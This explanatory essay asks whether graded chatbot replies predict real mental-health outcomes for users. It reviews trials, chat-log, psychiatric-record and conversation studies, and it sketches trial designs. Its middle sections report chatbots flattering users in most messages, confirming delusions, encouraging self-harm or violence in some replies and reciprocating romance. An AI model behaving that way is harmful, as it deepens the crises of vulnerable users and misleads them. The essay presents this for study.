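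The other argument is that outcome data take too long to collect. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, explain that many factors affect how patients feel, function or survive, which dilutes the effect of any one treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, that of every 100 people at high risk of suicide, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that rate applied to a chatbot's high-risk users, and a new version cut it by a tenth, a trial would need more than 50,000 such users per version to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to follow them for two years, by which time the company would have replaced both versions.

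Companies could get an answer sooner by studying more common outcomes, such as whether users feel worse or see a doctor, but they would still need a faster way to decide whether to release next month's model. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates in early drug trials, which can show whether a drug is promising enough to justify a large trial. Similarly, a company can reasonably hold back a model because it gives more dangerous replies, even without proof that anyone would be hurt, but it needs better evidence before it tells the public that users are safer.

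Grades substitute best for patient outcomes when nearly all clinicians would reject the same replies. Where clinicians disagree, as they often do about replies to suicidal users, a higher score may only mean that the model's replies have moved toward one school of thought. Researchers can't find out which school is right by grading more replies, but they might by following up with users.

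## What is known about outcomes for users

Researchers have rarely followed up with chatbot users after a bad reply. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles from searches that ended in November 2025 and concluded that the causal link between harmful replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched". Later studies have examined real conversations and medical records, but none seems to have linked a change in response grades to a change in patient outcomes.

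Most of the research examines chatbots' replies rather than what happens to users afterwards. Diel and colleagues reviewed 29 articles about using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 of which tested how chatbots answered prepared prompts. They also reviewed seven articles about chatbots and psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested replies to simulated users. They deliberately excluded research that focused on benefits, and they didn't assess the quality of the studies, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, a summary of an expert panel, has a section headed "Chatbots are Likely Harming People, But We Can’t Measure How Much".

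### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

The randomized trial most directly relevant to ChatGPT came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows some of the differences among the 981 people who finished, in points on each questionnaire.

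| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. Participants' loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 points at the start, so a difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The largest effect of a voice or topic is on emotional dependence, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

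The last row is a correlation rather than an experimental result, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. That suggests the association exists at least partly because poor mental health leads to heavy use.

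Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it. Average loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial also provides little evidence about people in crisis. Any adult fluent in English could enroll, and the published criteria don't exclude people at risk of suicide. But the four main outcomes didn't include suicidal thoughts or attempts. If 0.6% of adults attempt suicide in a year, fewer than one attempt would be expected among 981 people in four weeks. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished. The researchers dropped participants who skipped the daily conversation three days in a row or returned surveys late, and someone whose mental health was getting worse might well do either.

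One part of the trial comes unusually close to comparing graded replies with users' outcomes. Fang and colleagues had language models check ChatGPT's messages for 18 helpful or unhelpful behaviors, and the text version generally did best. Its messages showed empathy 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. They ignored users' boundaries 3% of the time, compared with 14% for the expressive voice. Yet questionnaires showed that people who used text ended up, on average, slightly lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than people who used either voice, so choosing a version by its graded replies would have meant choosing the one with the worst average results on these measures.

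This is weak evidence against response grades in general. Typing and speaking differ in many ways besides the content of the replies, and Fang and colleagues suggest that people may disclose more when they type because nobody can overhear them. They also adjusted the results for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the version people used. The advantage of the voice versions was smaller among heavy users.

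### Therapy chatbots and flattering replies

Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots measure symptoms, which are much closer to patient outcomes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports possible benefits for depression and anxiety from two other therapy chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, but describes the evidence as preliminary, with many feasibility and observational studies.

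A comparison with a waiting list tends to overstate the treatment's benefit. People on the list know they are getting no treatment, so part of the difference may come from the attention and hope that any program offers. The comparison also can't show which replies helped. To find that out, researchers would have to compare two versions of the same chatbot that differ in how often they give undesired responses.

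The results of therapy chatbot trials may not carry over to general-purpose chatbots either. People who join these trials have recognized a problem and agreed to work on it, unlike a manic user who asks ChatGPT for help with a business plan.

Flattery is easier to study experimentally, because researchers can make a chatbot more or less agreeable and see how people react. Moore and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), whose title gives its main result, and work that uses simulation to show how flattery might lead to delusional beliefs. These findings make it more plausible that an agreeable chatbot can harm someone who is becoming psychotic. But intentions reported in an experiment are very different from a psychotic episode, and the simulation did not involve patients.

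### People who came to harm

It would be unethical to randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages their delusions, so researchers have started with people who came to harm and looked back at their chatbot use.

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Many came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. A language model labeled every message for 28 kinds of behavior. Its labels matched the researchers' only moderately (a kappa of 0.57), but the researchers checked every message it had labeled as suicidal or violent.

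The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, flattered users in more than 70% of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts, 17% and 33%.

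These logs show that some people in serious trouble received replies that almost any clinician would reject. Like the chats in *DelusionEval*, they can't show how often this happens, and there was no comparison group to help establish the cause. If GPT-4o flattered users who didn't become deluded just as much, flattery alone doesn't explain why these 19 did.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people talking, but users who were in love might have talked longer anyway.

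A case-control study would be a better test. Researchers would match each person who became ill with several people who didn't but were similar in age, psychiatric history and chatbot use. They would then compare the replies each person received before the illness began. Companies hold the logs such a study needs. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized data on harmful events, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

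### Psychiatric records

Studies of medical records don't rely on volunteers. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of patients with mental illness (about 54,000, according to Futurism) for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers who read the notes judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

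The 38 patients are about 7 in 10,000, but the true share could be far higher because patients were counted only if a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. It could also be lower, because some of the 38 might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot. The clinicians' notes don't include the conversations, so nobody can grade the replies these patients received.

The number of such notes rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. Changes in awareness would also distort any attempt to check a safety update by counting notes. If an update halved the harm while clinicians became twice as likely to ask about chatbots, the number of notes would stay the same.

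Østergaard thinks the evidence is already strong enough for a warning. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he calls chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Both positions are reasonable, because a psychiatrist can advise a patient with schizophrenia to be careful based on a plausible mechanism and a few dozen cases, but a company that claims to have reduced harm needs a measured effect.

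In individual cases, a chatbot's effect can be hard to separate from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a chatbot that supported a patient's delusions. The clinicians didn't consider the chatbot the primary cause, but they thought it had influenced the patient's behavior and engagement with treatment. A better chatbot might have made the illness shorter or milder without preventing it, and a study that counted only new cases of psychosis would miss that benefit.

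### Signs of harm in ordinary conversations

Anthropic used Claude to analyze a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from its own traffic during one week in December 2025, without researchers reading them (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judgments or actions that didn't fit their values. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

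The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't return to the chatbot to say so. But false alarms can inflate a figure this small. If 1 in 5,000 conversations were wrongly flagged as showing distorted beliefs, those errors would account for about two fifths of the 0.048%.

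Each of the three studies measured something different, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of how common harm is.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Whom they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | People with delusional chats who had reported harm | 19 people | Everyone who didn't come forward |
| Aarhus University | Patients whose notes suggested harm | 38 of about 54,000 | Patients whose clinicians didn't ask |
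| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of a distorted belief | 0.048% | Users who showed no sign of it in that conversation |

Sharma and colleagues come closest to putting grades and outcomes in the same data set, because Claude rated both the danger in each conversation and any signs of actual harm. However, both ratings come from the same grader reading the same transcript, and the study didn't follow anyone beyond a single conversation. It therefore can't show whether a user who seemed convinced of a conspiracy had dropped the idea days later or was in hospital.

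The study shows that user satisfaction is a poor measure of outcomes. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users may like having their belief in a conspiracy confirmed. A company that checked its grades against thumbs-up ratings could conclude that its safer replies were worse.

A conversation can also fail an audit even though the user feels better afterward. In Slingshot's audit of its chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues counted three conversations about self-injury as failures because Ash hadn't provided crisis resources. In one of them, the user left feedback saying that they had wanted to hurt themselves that morning and that the urge had gone after the conversation. This is only one comment, and the urge might have passed anyway. But without it, nobody would have known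 that the user felt better, because the audit recorded only a failure.

### How many users a trial would need

A randomized comparison of two chatbot versions could settle much of this, if it were large enough. If *p*₀ is the yearly rate of an outcome with the old version and *p*₁ the rate with the new one, the number of users needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

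*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

In the United States, about 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, and about 0.6% of adults report an attempt. Chatbot users may have higher or lower rates. The other two starting rates in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Starting rate | Users per group, 20% change | Users per group, 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year | 0.014% | 2.5 million | 10.7 million |
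| Suicide attempt within a year | 0.6% | 59,000 | 247,000 |
| Attempt within a year, among users who have shown signs of suicidal intent | 5% | 6,700 | 28,000 |
| Seeing a doctor or therapist within a month, among the same users | 20% | 1,700 | 6,500 |

A 20% fall in suicides or attempts among all users is optimistic, because many people who attempt suicide never mention it to a chatbot, so better replies can't help them. If half of those who attempt suicide discuss it with the chatbot beforehand, and the update prevents a fifth of the attempts in that half, attempts among all users fall by only 10%. Halving the expected effect in this way roughly quadruples the number of users a study needs.

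Most medical researchers could not enrol this many people, but the largest chatbot companies could. Two groups of 10.7 million would be less than 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI could assign them to two versions of the chatbot in an afternoon. Finding out what happened to them would be much harder, because a chatbot company doesn't learn when a user dies or goes to hospital.

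Enrolling people already at risk is more efficient. The company has to identify them from messages they sent before being assigned a version, because the version can affect who discloses suicidal thoughts.

### A staggered rollout

The simplest design uses a delay that may happen anyway. A company randomly chooses which users get an update now and which get it eight weeks later, then compares the two groups' outcomes during those eight weeks.

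An eight-week window leaves fewer outcomes to compare. At a yearly rate of 0.6%, about 0.09% of users would attempt suicide in that time, so the company would need about 380,000 users per group to detect a 20% fall in attempts, instead of 59,000 followed for a year. The shorter window would also miss slower effects, such as a gradual loss of friends over a year. It would catch many cases like those described in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbot safety, in which users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

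One rollout can show whether one update helped. To test whether response grades can stand in for user outcomes, as researchers have tested blood pressure as a stand-in for health outcomes, a company would have to compare grades with outcomes across perhaps ten updates. If the grades didn't predict outcomes, the company would know that its taxonomies or graders were missing something that affects users.

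Another design needs no rollout because it uses the chance variation in a chatbot's replies. For example, when a consenting user has written something ambiguous about wanting to disappear, the company has the same model answer that message 50 times and finds that 20% of the replies are undesired. After doing this for many users, it takes those whose messages carry the same 20% risk and compares the ones who got a bad reply with the rest. Chance decided which reply each person got, so the two groups should be alike in other respects, including how ill they were.

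If a good reply raised the share of people who saw a doctor or therapist within a month from 20% to 24%, the company could detect the increase with about 5,000 such users. It would have to reproduce the original conditions exactly, including the model version and any memory of earlier chats. A single reply may also have too little effect to measure, since people in distress often receive dozens.

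### Surveys and health records

Follow-up surveys are the cheapest way to learn what happened to users. A company could ask consenting users after a week and again after two months whether they had contacted anyone for help, how distressed they felt and whether they had hurt themselves. The commentary on gradual harm also lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can develop even when no message is overtly unsafe. A few survey questions might reveal these effects, which grading individual replies could miss entirely.

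Many people won't answer the survey. On the peer-support app Koko, 41% of users replied to a follow-up about half a day after a crisis, and fewer would probably reply after two months. Nonresponse matters most if the two versions of the chatbot lose different kinds of users. If the new version drives away more of the suicidal users, the survey will mostly reach people who liked it. The company should report response rates for each group, and could email the surveys to reach people who have left the app.

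Contact with care is a useful short-term outcome because it is common and can change within weeks. But it is a surrogate, like the clicks on helpline buttons in the Dutch trial. An increase is less encouraging if people join a six-month waiting list than if they get treatment that works. A company could use this measure to decide whether a longer study is worthwhile.

Health records can show hospital admissions and deaths even when people don't answer surveys. With users' consent, an independent body such as a university could match their accounts to their records. The company would send it a list of participants and the chatbot version each had used, the health service would send the outcomes, and the independent body would release only the totals for each group. This would keep medical histories from the company and chats from the health service.

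Medical records omit suicide attempts that did not lead to medical care. If half of all attempts led to care, the recorded rate would be 0.3% a year, and a trial would need about 117,000 users per group to detect a 20% fall. A country with good national registers could provide that many. But a trial of suicide deaths would need 5 million people in total, most of the population of Denmark, so it would have to combine several countries.

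### Consent and the ethics of waiting

People should decide whether to take part when they are well. Asking for medical records during a suicidal conversation is inappropriate, and inviting only users the company has flagged would reveal that it had flagged them. The company could instead invite everyone in a country when they open an account or change their settings, and ask again later whether they still agree. It should get their initial agreement before assigning anyone to a version, so that the version can't influence who agrees.

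Volunteers will still differ from other users. A person with paranoid delusions is unlikely to let a technology company link their chats to their hospital records, so a study may miss many of the people researchers are most concerned about. The company could estimate how much this skews the results by comparing volunteers with other users on measures it already has, such as how often its detector flags each group.

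Researchers running the surveys need a clinician or crisis service ready to respond if someone writes that they plan to kill themselves that night. This help may benefit people in both groups and make the difference between the versions harder to detect, but that drawback is acceptable.

The most serious objection to a randomized trial is that it withholds a safer model from half of its participants. Suppose the update in the staggered rollout would prevent a fifth of suicide attempts. The 380,000 users who waited eight weeks would then make about 70 attempts that the update could have prevented. If the company already knew this, making them wait would be wrong.

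A company usually doesn't know whether an update will be better for users. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance, and newer versions of several chatbots gave up sooner when users declined help. People who get an update first may therefore be worse off than those who wait. If a company already releases updates in stages, choosing who gets them first at random changes only who waits.

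A company should still fix some faults for everyone at once. If a model has been helping users plan a suicide, no trial result could justify leaving that behavior in place for eight weeks. Trials are better suited to questions on which clinicians disagree, such as whether a chatbot should bring up a crisis line again after a user has refused it, or first ask why they refused. Because clinicians disagree, neither group gets care known to be worse. An independent committee should check the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial if one version proves dangerous.
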